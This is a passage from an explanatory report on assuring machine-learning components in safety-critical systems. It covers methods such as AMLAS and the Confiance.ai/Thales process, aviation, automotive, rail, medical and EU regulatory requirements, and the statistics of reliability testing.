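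Even a perfect estimate of the capability index would describe the training recipe, not the network in the car. A brake-disc factory sells all the discs it makes, so its index describes what customers receive. The carmaker trains 30 networks, picks one and copies it into every vehicle. If that network's true miss rate is 2.7%, every car fails the requirement, however good the other 29 networks were. If it is 1.7%, every car meets the requirement, even though the recipe is not capable. The carmaker therefore needs to test the shipped network itself, with a sealed test of the compressed version on the car's chip and separate results for groups such as wheelchair users.

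The index becomes useful again when the carmaker retrains, because each retraining runs the recipe again and can produce a different model. If each update had a 5% risk of breaking the requirement, a carmaker that sent out twelve a year without testing them would have about a 46% chance of shipping at least one that breaks it.

### AMLAS

A team could apply all these controls without showing an assessor how the resulting files support a safety case. Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method from the University of York, connects the files to that case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) presented the first version. The revised version, in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), has six stages, 18 activities and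 36 lettered artefacts (documents, datasets and models). At the end of each stage, the team fills in a template argument that links its claims to the evidence.

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that finds stop signs. The table gives the main artefacts, with their letters.

| Stage | What the team produces or uses | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements (A), descriptions of the environment (B), system (C) and component (D), and safety requirements for the component (E) | Detect a sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, report a false sign in under 1% of frames, and place signs within 1.2 metres |
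| 2. Requirements | Measurable requirements for the model (H) and results of checking them against the safety requirements (J) | Reach a set score across stated levels of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage |
| 3. Data | Data requirements (L) and their justification (M), development data (N), internal test data (O), verification data (P), a log of how the team made the data (Q) and validation results (S) | Remove German signs that UK roads do not use, and add synthetic images of heavy rain |
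| 4. Learning | A log of development decisions (U), the model (V) and internal test results (X) | Train many candidates and choose the best balance between misses and false alarms |
| 5. Verification | Results on data that played no part in development (Z) and a justification of those data (AA) | Add difficult cases, and find how much fog makes the model fail |
| 6. Deployment | A log of assumptions (DD), the platform's specification (EE) and validation report (FF), and an integration test plan (GG) with its results (HH) | Repeat the verification after compressing the model for the car's computer |

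The method's strength is that each requirement has to follow from an earlier one. The 95% figure, for instance, is derived from three numbers, each of which an assessor can dispute: the acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, the number of signs a car meets in that distance, and the number of frames it gets of each sign.

The example also shows that much still depends on judgement. At ten frames a second, a false sign in just under 1% of frames means one roughly every ten seconds. The car must therefore wait for several detections before it brakes, and the requirement is adequate only if false signs do not come in clusters. The levels listed for the conditions in the second stage give 1,728 combinations. Under the data requirement, the team must include samples of each viable combination and justify which ones it leaves out.

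The score in the second stage is mean average precision, which combines misses, false alarms and badly placed boxes in one number and must reach 0.90. A single number can hide a bad result on one of the three, so Paterson and colleagues require the team to show that a model reaching the threshold also meets the three original requirements.

AMLAS covers many of the controls described above, including independent verification data and fresh checks at every update. It makes less use of repeated runs. In the stop-sign example, the team chooses among models from different runs but doesn't use the differences between runs to measure how reliable the recipe is. AMLAS was also designed mainly for supervised learning that finishes before the system goes into use. It covers only the learned component and depends on other engineers having identified the hazards correctly.

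### SMIRK, a published application

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency braking system designed to avoid hitting pedestrians on rural roads. Borg and colleagues believe this was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by anyone other than its inventors. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its developers stress that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle.

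The project began with one requirement for the whole system, that SMIRK brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. A hazard workshop identified two ways it could fail, by missing a pedestrian or by braking when no collision is imminent, which the team calls ghost braking. The driver can usually correct a miss by braking, but cannot counteract ghost braking.

From there the team wrote numerical requirements for the network. Within 50 metres, it may miss at most 7% of pedestrians, and it must place them within 50 centimetres of their true position. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it may miss a pedestrian in no more than one image. A detector that missed 7% of pedestrians at random would meet the first requirement but fail this last one, because it would miss the pedestrian in two or more images in about 4% of sequences. The sequence requirement also accounts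 for clustered misses, which a per-image rate does not capture.

Reviewers from all the partner organisations then held two formal inspections of the requirements and the data specification. Each reviewer read the documents alone, from an assigned point of view, before the group met to compare findings. The overlap between their findings provided an estimate of how much work remained. If two people searching independently find mostly the same problems, few are probably left, whereas little overlap suggests many more.

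The team produced all 34 artefacts that the 2021 version prescribes, published them with the software and released 185 gigabytes of labelled images. The safety case was large even for such a restricted operating domain. Borg and colleagues learned that the formula for choosing between models contains essential trade-offs, so everyone on the project needs to agree on it. Giving misses and ghost braking equal weight is a safety decision, even if a programmer set it as the default. They also learned that simulated data are especially limited as a source of negative examples, the things a detector should ignore. A simulator contains only the objects somebody put into it, while real roads contain statues, scarecrows and much else that looks roughly human.

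SMIRK shows that outsiders can follow AMLAS from beginning to end. However, the project took two years, left out security, and used a simulated rural road, which is very different from a city in winter.

### The Confiance.ai and Thales method

French industry has developed a similar method through Confiance.ai, a publicly funded research programme launched in 2021 with partners including Airbus, Renault and Thales. Unlike AMLAS, which is structured as an argument, the French method is organised around the engineers' work.

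Thales adds a layer of "algorithm engineering" between designing the whole system and writing its software. It also replaces the conventional V-shaped development process with a W-shaped one. In the first V, engineers turn system requirements into requirements for the model, collect data, train the model, and verify the result on their own computers. The chosen model then becomes the specification for the second V, in which other engineers implement it on the target hardware. They repeat the original tests and measure the model's worst-case running time, memory use and power consumption. This division makes it easier to tell whether an error came from training or from compression.

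The engineers describe the operating domain by working down from what the system must do and up from what the data contain, then reconciling the two. If the system has to work in snow and the dataset contains none, they find the mismatch before training begins. Mattioli and colleagues add that each requirement on the larger system should lead to a requirement on the model, on the data or on both, with tolerances where they apply.

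Unlike AMLAS, Thales also covers AI built from written rules. It holds that simple expert systems can follow existing standards, but that complex reasoning systems need the new layer as much as neural networks do.

Accounts differ on how complete the method is. In *MBSE to Support Engineering of Trustworthy AI-Based Critical Systems*, Awadid, Robert and Langlois modelled it as linked diagrams that an engineer can open step by step. To check robustness, for example, the engineer first tests the model on altered data, and attempts a mathematical proof only if the tests go well, because proofs require substantial resources. In 2024, Awadid and colleagues reported that the diagrams did not yet cover every step. Each technique had been through a trial on its own, but no trial had chained several together on one project.

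Thales' *Building Trustworthy AI for Critical Systems* is much more confident. It quotes Fateh Kaakai, a co-author of the white paper, who says that passengers can board an aircraft with AI because a framework "guarantees the safe integration of AI". The white paper offers no such guarantee for systems that change quickly. Its example is a detector that must recognise tanks the enemy camouflaged overnight. Thales considers it infeasible to repeat the full W for every such update, because of the time and cost, and calls for research with the approving authorities into new methods. Kaakai's claim may be easier to defend for passenger aircraft, which change far more slowly than a battlefield, but it is still a company's statement about its own method.

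### A new engineering discipline

The National Academies found in 2025 that safely integrating machine learning into physical systems "requires a new engineering discipline" that draws on both machine learning and systems engineering. In their view, machine-learning researchers need to consider the whole system, and safety engineers need to accept what is distinctive about learned components.

The proposal keeps the phases of the V-model but changes the work in each. Scenario catalogues and data requirements go on the left arm, and data collection and training go at the bottom. On the right arm, a separate team tests every scenario and checks whether the network has learned a shortcut. One system, for example, distinguished bears from dogs by whether there was snow in the background. Engineers can expose such a shortcut by changing an image's background and seeing whether the answer changes.

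The larger change would be to the goal of training. Ordinary training lowers the average error, so it tends to sacrifice accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones. The National Academies want developers to set an accuracy target for each scenario, stricter where the harm would be worse, and to engineer the data until the network meets every target. They conclude that current machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards because these components "discount rare events" and cannot perform consistently across all operating conditions.

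Their agenda lists ten research gaps, beginning with tools for specifying data requirements. Others include practical ways to detect shortcuts, to express uncertainty about complicated predictions and to evaluate whole systems in use, which they call "largely a green field". Whatever tools appear, developers won't be able to check some assumptions before release. For example, if a network should raise an alarm at unfamiliar objects, they can test it only on unfamiliar objects that somebody thought of.

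This is an expert committee's judgement, not an experimental result, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that machine learning needs only tidier records. It also partly supports LeCun's defence, because a field that lacks an engineering discipline can acquire one, and several of the controls above already work.

### Complete records of a poor choice

One objection to this approach is that a team can give every file a version number and log every run, and still make a bad decision. The Ariane 5 programme had complete and traceable documents, but the rocket's first flight failed.

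The published AMLAS examples contain milder cases. In the stop-sign example, the developers may start from a network previously used in an autonomous truck, and they log as their rationale that they believe the driving scenes are similar enough. An assessor can learn from this entry exactly what the team did, but it does not show that the belief is true. Borg and colleagues took their 93% accuracy requirement for SMIRK from an example in the AMLAS guidance. They then checked it empirically, which is better than just copying it, but they did not derive it from the number of collisions people would accept.

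Data versions, fixed recipes and development logs do not answer the objection, because they only establish what happened. Other controls can show that a choice was wrong:

- A component-removal test can contradict the stated reason. The team could train ten detectors from the truck's network and ten from random weights, and compare their misses.
- A selection rule written in advance stops the team from inventing a reason afterwards.
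- A sealed test can reject a network that its developers have defended at length.
- An independent reviewer can ask why nobody tried the obvious alternative, provided that the reviewer has the authority to hold up the release.

These controls justify a choice only by showing that it worked better than the alternatives under the conditions tested. For example, a removal test could have justified using batch normalisation, but not the explanation engineers first gave for why it worked.

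### Evidence that the controls improve outcomes

Paterson and colleagues report that teams have applied AMLAS in healthcare, cars and aerospace, which shows that people can use it. They are still evaluating whether it is effective, through case studies that will give qualitative insights. They also leave questions open, including how to justify data requirements from a safety point of view.

The most informative of those applications is a system that supports the diagnosis of prostate cancer. After it went into clinical trials and clinical use, monitoring and feedback revealed a hazard that the design stages had missed. The system could correctly report cancer while marking too little of the affected tissue. The finding led the team to revisit its hazard analysis.

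The evidence for the French method comes largely from its sponsors. IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024) describes a trial at Renault, where quality managers had been reluctant to let an AI system check critical welds. The trial was the first end-to-end evaluation of the method, but the account gives no error rates from before and after. Air Liquide reports that its system for counting gas bottles reached a precision above 98% after engineers removed raindrops and snowflakes from the images and converted night scenes to day. This result is useful for image processing but provides little evidence about whether a controlled process produces safer systems. According to b2match's *European Trustworthy AI Association*, a non-profit body launched in 2025 now maintains the guidelines and tools.

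The evidence for individual controls is stronger than the evidence for the complete methods. Separating road data by location and correcting leakage in the civil-war studies both exposed badly inflated results, but neither case shows how many accidents such a control would prevent.

A direct test would give two teams the same task and budget, require only one of them to use the controls, and have outsiders count the dangerous faults in each finished system. Neither the AMLAS papers nor the Confiance.ai accounts report such a comparison. Conventional software assurance is not based on one either, but aircraft with software assured this way have flown safely for decades, and no learned pedestrian detector has a record that long.

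## What standards and regulators ask of the development process

Such controls are mostly voluntary. By late 2026, aviation had the most detailed description of how to develop a learned component, but it was not yet law, and the industry standard meant to accompany it was still a draft. In other industries, standards and regulators range from advising against AI in safety software to approving future retraining in advance.

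### AI in the older standards

IEC 61508 contains very little about AI. Its 2010 edition grades techniques for designing safety software and advises against one of them, "artificial intelligence – fault correction", at SIL 2, 3 and 4. It makes no recommendation at SIL 1. Developers may still use the technique at the higher levels if they give their reasons and the assessor agrees. The entry covers programs that predict and correct faults while a system is running, and the standard's description suggests deriving their rules from the specification. The committee probably had expert systems in mind rather than neural networks. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a chip maker's blog post, reads the entry more broadly, as advice against any AI above SIL 1.

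The rest of the standard is the larger obstacle for neural networks, because it assumes that people write requirements and then code. DO-178C makes the same assumption. At Level A, developers must show by testing that each condition in every decision in the code can change that decision's outcome by itself. An engineer can do this for the thrust reversers' two wheel sensors, but a network's weights contain no such decisions.

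*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) is a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Renault, the French railways and others. It argues that new practices must grow out of machine learning itself, much as engineers and regulators built the existing standards gradually and by consensus.

KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety in standards work, reported in 2022 that IEC 61508 had no usable provisions on AI (*Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*). The revision then under way was not going to add any, and experts were writing a separate report instead.

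### EASA's W-shaped process

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024. In it, EASA proposes "learning assurance", planned activities that give confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The finished model must also perform well enough, cope with new inputs and withstand disturbances. The process is W-shaped, like Thales' version described earlier. EASA traces the idea to a joint project in 2020.

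Suppose a company wants a camera system that finds the runway and guides the pilot towards it. The main steps are:

1. Requirements: engineers derive requirements for the learned component from those of the aircraft. They describe its operating domain as a list of parameters with ranges, such as distance to the runway, brightness and rain. They also write requirements for the data, covering where they come from, how people label them and how well they represent the operating domain.
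2. Data management: the team collects, labels and cleans the images, then divides them into training, validation and test sets. For safety-related uses, the test set may share no images with the other two. The team must be able to repeat every operation on the data and trace the results back to the source.
3. Preparation for training: before training starts, the team records the architecture, the loss, the method of choosing starting weights, the hardware and the performance it expects.
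4. Training: the team trains models and compares them on the validation set until one performs as required. It has to document the results, assess the effect of any compression and provide evidence that it can reproduce the training process.
5. Verification of the trained model: the team measures performance on the test set. It studies how much the result depends on the starting weights, the settings and small changes to the training data, and tries fog, images from outside the operating domain and deliberately misleading inputs. If the results lead it to change the data or settings, it may need a new test set.
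6. Implementation: engineers convert the model for the aircraft's computer. If the conversion changes the model's behaviour, they must return to the training stage and assess the change there.
7. Verification of the implemented model: the team repeats the tests of performance, stability and robustness and explains any differences from the trained model.
8. Checking the checks: reviewers confirm that the data and tests covered the whole operating domain. Engineers then verify the component's requirements in the complete system by conventional methods.

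This process addresses several weaknesses in ordinary practice. Step 5, for example, would require a developer to study the kind of differences that D'Amour and colleagues found between models trained with different random seeds. EASA also requires an assessment before developers reuse a model trained for another purpose, so the stop-sign team could not rely only on its belief that its scenes resembled those of an autonomous truck.

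### Objectives that are hard to meet

One objective asks for "generalisation bounds", mathematical limits on how much worse a model may do in use than in development. A classic bound, which EASA gives as an example, is

gap < √[(d × ln(2N ÷ d) + ln(1 ÷ δ)) ÷ N]

N is the number of training examples, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. The VC dimension, d, measures how many different patterns a type of model can fit. If d is one million, which is modest for a neural network, the team needs about 125 billion examples to guarantee a gap below one percentage point. EASA acknowledges that such bounds often require an unreasonable amount of data for large models.

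The alternative is to calculate a bound from the test set, which does not depend on the model's complexity:

gap < √[ln(1 ÷ δ) ÷ 2N]

Here N is the number of test images. About 15,000 are enough for the same one-point guarantee with 95% confidence. This is much more practical, but one point is a wide margin for a landing system, and narrowing it to a tenth of a point would take 1.5 million images. Both bounds also assume that the images are independent and come from the same conditions as the system's future inputs.

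Coverage is another difficulty. EASA wants developers to evaluate performance for every pair of operating parameters. Ten parameters at four levels each give more than a million combinations but only 720 pairs. A few dozen well-chosen images could include every pair, although measuring performance takes many more. Testing pairs could still miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, such as low sun, a wet runway and worn markings. Background scenery is even harder to cover because nobody can list every possible background. EASA therefore expects experts to judge case by case whether a dataset is complete. It also commissioned a two-year research project, which it describes as a search for concrete ways to meet the learning-assurance objectives.

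EASA admits that current technology may not meet some of its objectives. At first it will not approve learned components that include anything at development levels A or B, the two highest, so a trained network could not control the thrust reversers in the earlier example. It also rejects systems that keep learning in service.

### Where the aviation rules stand

The 2024 guidance is not binding, but companies can use it to prepare for approval, and EASA can apply it to individual projects. The first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, appeared on 10 November 2025. It responds to the EU's AI Act, and EASA intends it to prepare for AI in other areas of aviation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade-press article, describes the proposal's requirements as independent of any particular technology.

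Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the general framework to the rules for each aviation domain. EASA's (2026) paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific regulators lists the first proposal but not the second, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* describes the work on individual domains as continuing.

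The guidance is also changing. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation*, a 2025 paper, objected that the W-shaped process was suitable only for supervised learning, although it included initial ideas for other kinds of learning. In June 2026 EASA released a proposed third issue of the guidance that adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), symbolic AI and operations that don't require a human user to be present. Comments closed on 12 August.

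EASA also expects to draw on an industry standard called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, set up their joint committee in 2019, according to their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August of that year. The planned publication date has moved from December 2025 to June 2026 and then to 31 December 2026, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the document as a draft in October 2026. Worked examples and a report on reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027. Until the standard is published, aircraft makers have to agree their methods with regulators without an established industry standard to refer to.

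### Cars

Car safety engineers rely on two main standards that divide failures by cause. ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a memory error that corrupts a pedestrian detector's weights. ISO 21448 covers harm from a system that works as built but is not good enough for the situation, such as a detector that misses a wheelchair user.

Neither standard gives much detail on how training produces such a miss. ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 to connect the two standards to AI development. It covers safety requirements for the learned component, the dataset life cycle, safety analysis, testing, training tools and monitoring in use. It also requires developers to build an assurance argument that links the evidence to the safety requirements, as AMLAS does.

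The engineers would derive data requirements from the hazard to the wheelchair user, then look for ways the dataset could cause a miss, such as having too few night-time images. The document leaves them to decide what miss rate is acceptable and how many images they need.

ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which is more provisional than a full international standard. Following it is voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it.

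### General functional safety, rail and nuclear power

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, is the report that KAN described as a bridge between AI and functional safety. Standards Australia's *Artificial intelligence* (2024) lists the three uses of AI that TR 5469 covers. A network may perform a safety function, for example by detecting a person and stopping a machine. Conventional equipment may protect people from a machine that AI controls, as when a light curtain stops a robot. Or engineers may use AI to develop a safety function that contains no AI.

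The report also divides AI technology into three classes. Developers can assess the first with existing standards. The second requires additional methods, and suitable ones are available. No adequate set of methods is known for the third. These classes are more useful than a single verdict on AI because a small decision tree and a deep network can fall into different ones.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence*, includes a method that comes directly from factory process control. Engineers examine each training step, list how it could go wrong and decide how they would detect each failure. At the labelling step, for instance, they might list "labeller skips half-hidden people" and add an independent audit of whole images. But TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes methods without imposing requirements. A planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add requirements, and its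 committee was still drafting it in 2025.

Rail standards have been more restrictive than IEC 61508. EN 50128, the European rail software standard of 2011, advised against AI for fault correction at all four integrity levels. Its replacement, EN 50716, uses the broader heading "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning". *Railway Applications*, a document on a planned amendment, proposes guidance and examples for AI in areas that are not safety-critical. The amendment would also clarify that the table covers the design of safety software and does not strictly apply to support tools. A railway company would therefore find it easier to justify AI that helps engineers review software than AI that controls a signal.

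The nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint principles for AI in 2024. The regulators suggest judging a system by the consequences of its failure and by how much autonomy it has. The principles are not requirements, and nuclear software standards such as IEC 60880 are still written for conventional code.

### Medical devices and planned retraining

The FDA has dealt most directly with retraining. A manufacturer normally needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. In 2022 Congress gave the agency explicit power to approve predetermined change control plans, which set out changes in advance. The FDA published final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025.

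A plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Suppose a company sells software that detects eye disease and expects to retrain it for a new camera. The plan would state how many new images the company will collect, who will label them and how it will keep the test images separate. It would also set the lowest acceptable detection rate, perhaps separately for each camera. The company can use the plan to release the retrained model without another application, but only if the model passes these tests.

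This is close to process control, because the company has to state the step beforehand and accept a limit on its result, though it does not have to predict every effect of retraining. Much depends on the tests, because an average detection rate can hide new errors here too. The plan is also limited in scope, so the company could not use it to start diagnosing a different disease.

### The EU AI Act

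The AI Act imposes broader duties on providers of high-risk AI. Their training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also examine the data for biases that could affect health and safety. As part of their quality-management system, they must have written procedures for design, testing, data management and changes, and they must explain their main design choices in their technical records.

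The EU is supposed to take these duties into account when it writes rules for aircraft, trains and cars, which is why EASA's proposal responds to the Act. The Act does not apply all of the duties directly to those industries. It affects medical devices more directly.

The high-risk duties were due to take effect in August 2026 for stand-alone systems and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

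In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases before companies continue frontier training runs, which train the most capable general-purpose models. The documents described here mostly control when a company may sell or use a system, rather than when it may continue training one.

### How the demands compare

| Document | Data | Repeatability | Justification of choices | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
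| EASA guidance, 2024 | Define the operating domain; show that data are traceable, representative and independent | Give evidence that the training process is reproducible and stable | Record requirements for the model and its training; justify how complex it is | Repeat the activities that the change affects; no learning in service |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Derive data requirements from safety requirements; analyse the dataset for weaknesses | Justify confidence in training software and tools | Link choices and evidence in an assurance argument | Monitor the system in use and reassess changed versions |
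| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Describes methods of data preparation | Describes records and analysis of the training process | Relates the choice of methods to the type and use of AI | Describes ways to handle drift in the data |
| FDA change control plan | State how the company will collect, label and separate new data | Describe the retraining method in advance | Explain each planned change and assess its risks | Release without a new application if the model passes agreed tests |
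| EU AI Act | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data; examine them for bias | Keep technical records and written procedures | Record the reasons for the main design choices | Reassess substantial changes unless the first assessment covered them |

EASA makes the most specific demands on repeatability. The records required by the AI Act could help an assessor reconstruct a training run, but the Act does not require the provider to show that a second run would produce a similar model.

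### Required activities and pass criteria

These documents mostly require activities and leave developers to propose the pass criteria. EASA expects applicants to define acceptable levels for robustness and stability, because those levels depend on the use. The AI Act requires testing against thresholds that the provider sets beforehand. FDA reviewers can reject a company's criteria, but the agency's guidance sets no detection rate that every device must reach.

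This makes sense because a system that suggests radio frequencies to a pilot can tolerate more errors than one that finds the runway. EASA's process also limits how easy a target developers can choose, because they have to feed the measured performance back into the aircraft's safety assessment.

Conventional standards do not set an acceptable number of software faults either, but many of the activities they require have a clear end point. For example, an assessor can check whether every requirement has a test. Checking whether a dataset has the "necessary level of completeness" is much harder, and two competent assessors may disagree. EASA's rule about pairs of parameters is one of the few data coverage requirements with a similarly clear end point.

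### Learned components already in approved systems

Learned components are already used in approved safety systems. Since July 2026, the EU has required all new cars sold there to have automatic braking for pedestrians, and suppliers such as Mobileye have long used trained networks to recognise pedestrians. Approval under UN Regulation 152 is based largely on track tests of the whole car. In the pedestrian test, a child-sized dummy crosses the road at 5 km/h in daylight, and the car must avoid it or slow down by a set amount.

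The regulation sets numerical pass criteria but no requirements for training data. It allows up to 10% of the pedestrian test runs to fail, provided that the car passes each scenario in two runs. Even passing 30 independent runs without a failure shows, with 95% confidence, only that the car fails in fewer than about 10% of such encounters, whereas the earlier example needed a failure rate of one in 10,000. The driver remains responsible for braking, so regulators can accept weaker evidence than they would need for a driverless car.

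Evidence from patients was central to the FDA's 2018 authorisation of IDx-DR, a diagnostic device that detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist's interpretation. The device is not a safety function in the sense of IEC 61508, but a patient can lose their sight if it misses a case. Michael Abràmoff and colleagues tested it on 900 people at ten primary-care sites, with targets fixed in advance. It detected 87.2% of the people with more than mild disease, against a target of 85%, and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others, against a target of 82.5%. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate was 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true rate could have been below the target.

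The FDA also required software design documents, a hazard analysis and a protocol for identifying later changes that could affect safety. In aviation, by contrast, EASA's September 2026 paper names no certified learned component and describes cockpit assistance and other safety-related uses as under exploration.

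## Whether testing and safeguards can make up for weak process control

The patient trial behind IDx-DR and the track tests for automatic braking both evaluate a finished product. Some safety engineers would rely much more on such evidence, because whether a car hits a pedestrian depends on what it does on the road, not on how it was designed. If a network passes demanding tests and other equipment catches its remaining mistakes, it may not matter that its developers developed it by trial and error.

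### How much a stricter process achieves

Conventional standards prescribe more rigorous methods at higher integrity levels, assuming that those methods lead to fewer dangerous failures. McDermid (2001), in *Software Safety*, looked for evidence that risk varies with the level. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, quote his assessment: "At minimum the assumption seems questionable." McDermid did not consider his evidence conclusive. In another 2001 paper, he and David Pumfrey discussed why experts disagreed on how to develop safety-critical software, and argued for judging each product on evidence about that product.

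Some data from the time support him. *Issues in Safety Assurance* (Thomas, 2003) summarises a study in which German and Mooney used automatic analysis to look for defects in avionics code written to Levels A and B. They found no significant difference between the two levels. The programming language seemed to matter far more. Code in C had one defect in every 6 to 60 lines, while code in SPARK, a language designed for automatic checking, had one in 250. About 1% of the defects had safety implications.

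The study suggests that some development choices matter a great deal and that the integrity level is a poor guide to them. It does not show that process is useless, because A and B are neighbouring levels with similar objectives and a defect in code may never cause a failure in flight. Thomas wanted to abandon integrity levels altogether, arguing that they set failure rates nobody can demonstrate, which leads engineers to concentrate on satisfying the standard.

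Railways have since provided more data. In *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, Short (2019) counted about 710 million operating hours for four kinds of electronic interlocking and one kind of on-board train control, all built to SIL 4 or its equivalent. He knew of no accident caused by an unsafe failure of this equipment. Cautiously assuming there had been one, he calculated a rate of 1.4 accidents per billion hours.

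But SIL 4 sets a target for unsafe failures, most of which cause no accident. Short estimated their number by analogy with trains that pass red signals, which in Britain led to about one accident in 500 cases. His estimate implies an unsafe failure rate between one in a million and one in ten million per hour, which is the range the standards set for SIL 2. He thinks the result might have reached the edge of the SIL 4 range if he had been able to include axle counters and trackside units. The study therefore does not establish whether the equipment met the SIL 4 target. It also cannot show that the strict process reduced failures, because he did not compare SIL 4 equipment with equipment built less strictly.

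Aviation has the best record. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reports that no airliner has been lost in passenger service because software developed to DO-178B or its successor failed to implement its requirements correctly. In the accidents where software contributed, the requirements were wrong. An Airbus A320 overran the runway in Warsaw in 1993 partly because its thrust reversers and spoilers followed a two-wheel rule like the one in the earlier example. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the software followed its requirements when it pushed the nose down after a sensor failed.

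Conventional process control seems to work well for turning requirements into code, but much less well for finding wrong requirements. Training a network doesn't involve turning requirements into code, so even a very orderly project would lack much of what has worked in aviation.

Still, an assessor who judges only the product has to take its test results on trust. Habli and colleagues argue that a good process does not guarantee a safe product but does give reasons to trust evidence such as test results. For example, only an examination of how researchers had split the road data revealed that the mapping networks' scores were inflated.

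### How long a test has to run

Suppose a system fails at an average rate of p per hour, and failures come independently. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is

e^(−pt)

If the engineers see no failure in t hours, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below p once a system with that rate would have had only a 5% chance of lasting so long. Setting e^(−pt) to 0.05 gives pt = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so

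t = 3 ÷ p

The requirement for 30,000 pedestrian encounters without a miss came from the same rule, with encounters in place of hours.

| Failure rate to rule out, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time with 1,000 machines running continuously |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 342 years |

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded in the early 1990s that no statistical method could get round this. Habli and colleagues trace to them the estimate of around 115,000 years mentioned at the start, which is a billion hours on one machine. By the formula above, that would give only 63% confidence. If one failure occurs and the engineers leave the system unchanged, they can still reach 95% confidence after 4.7 ÷ p hours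 in total, but they will have left a known dangerous fault unfixed.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that engineers might build a system that fails less than once in a billion hours, but they would not know they had succeeded until the system had been in use for a very long time. According to Habli and colleagues, testing before release can in practice demonstrate rates of about one failure in 1,000 to 10,000 hours. This may be enough for a device that a doctor supervises, but it is far from enough for flight controls.

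### When the calculation holds

The rule requires the test to resemble real use. A fleet's 30 million hours in Arizona sunshine show very little about how it would perform in snow. The rule also assumes that every hour carries the same risk, which Daniels and Tudor think is usually false for software. They describe a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will run for 35,040 hours without a failure, then fail on 29 February 2020. Running a million copies for one hour each would not reveal the fault either, although under the rule that test counts the same as a million hours on one machine.

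Tudor's firm sells tools for proving software correct, so he has a commercial interest in that alternative. Peter Ladkin and Bev Littlewood argue instead that software failures can be treated as random, because nobody knows when the input that triggers a fault will arrive. The leap-year example shows only that this assumption can fail when a program depends on dates or on its own past. Daniels and Tudor accept that it may hold for a simple interlock with no memory. A network that judges each image separately has no memory either, but successive images show the same pedestrian in the same light, so an hour of driving contains far fewer independent trials than images.

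The rule also assumes that the system stays the same. Suppose 1,000 cars run continuously and the carmaker sends them a retrained network every month. Each version runs for about 730,000 hours, which can rule out a rate of about four failures per million hours. That limit is 40 times weaker than the one failure per ten million hours that the fleet could have ruled out by running a single version for 3.4 years. To add the months together, the carmaker needs a reason to believe that each new network is at least as safe as the last. Such a reason is hard to find because retraining can change every weight.

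In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop accepts that testing cannot demonstrate the low failure rates avionics needs. He argues that engineers can still claim more safety than their tests show, because other equipment may prevent an accident and because engineers correct faults after the first failures. The argument from correcting faults is weaker for a learned component, because engineers cannot be sure that retraining has removed a fault or that it has added no new ones.

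### What confidence before the test is worth

A clean test counts for more if engineers already have good reasons to trust the system. Let θ be the probability, judged before the test, that it contains no dangerous fault. If it does contain one, nobody knows how often the fault will cause a failure. Conservative Bayesian inference assumes whatever rate p makes the prediction worst. After t hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another T hours is at least the lowest value, over all possible p, of

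[θ + (1 − θ)e^(−p(t + T))] ÷ [θ + (1 − θ)e^(−pt)]

A fault-free system is certain to survive, so θ appears on its own. The other terms are the chances that a faulty system survives. The worst value of the failure rate p is in the middle of the range, because a very high rate would probably have shown up in the test and a very low one would do little harm afterwards.

Suppose the engineers want to predict ten times as many hours as they have tested. The chance of surviving that long is at least 96% if θ is 95%, at least 60% if θ is 50%, and at least 28% if θ is 20%. If θ is zero, the formula gives no guarantee. In every case, most of the guaranteed confidence comes from the engineers' earlier judgement and only a little from the clean test.

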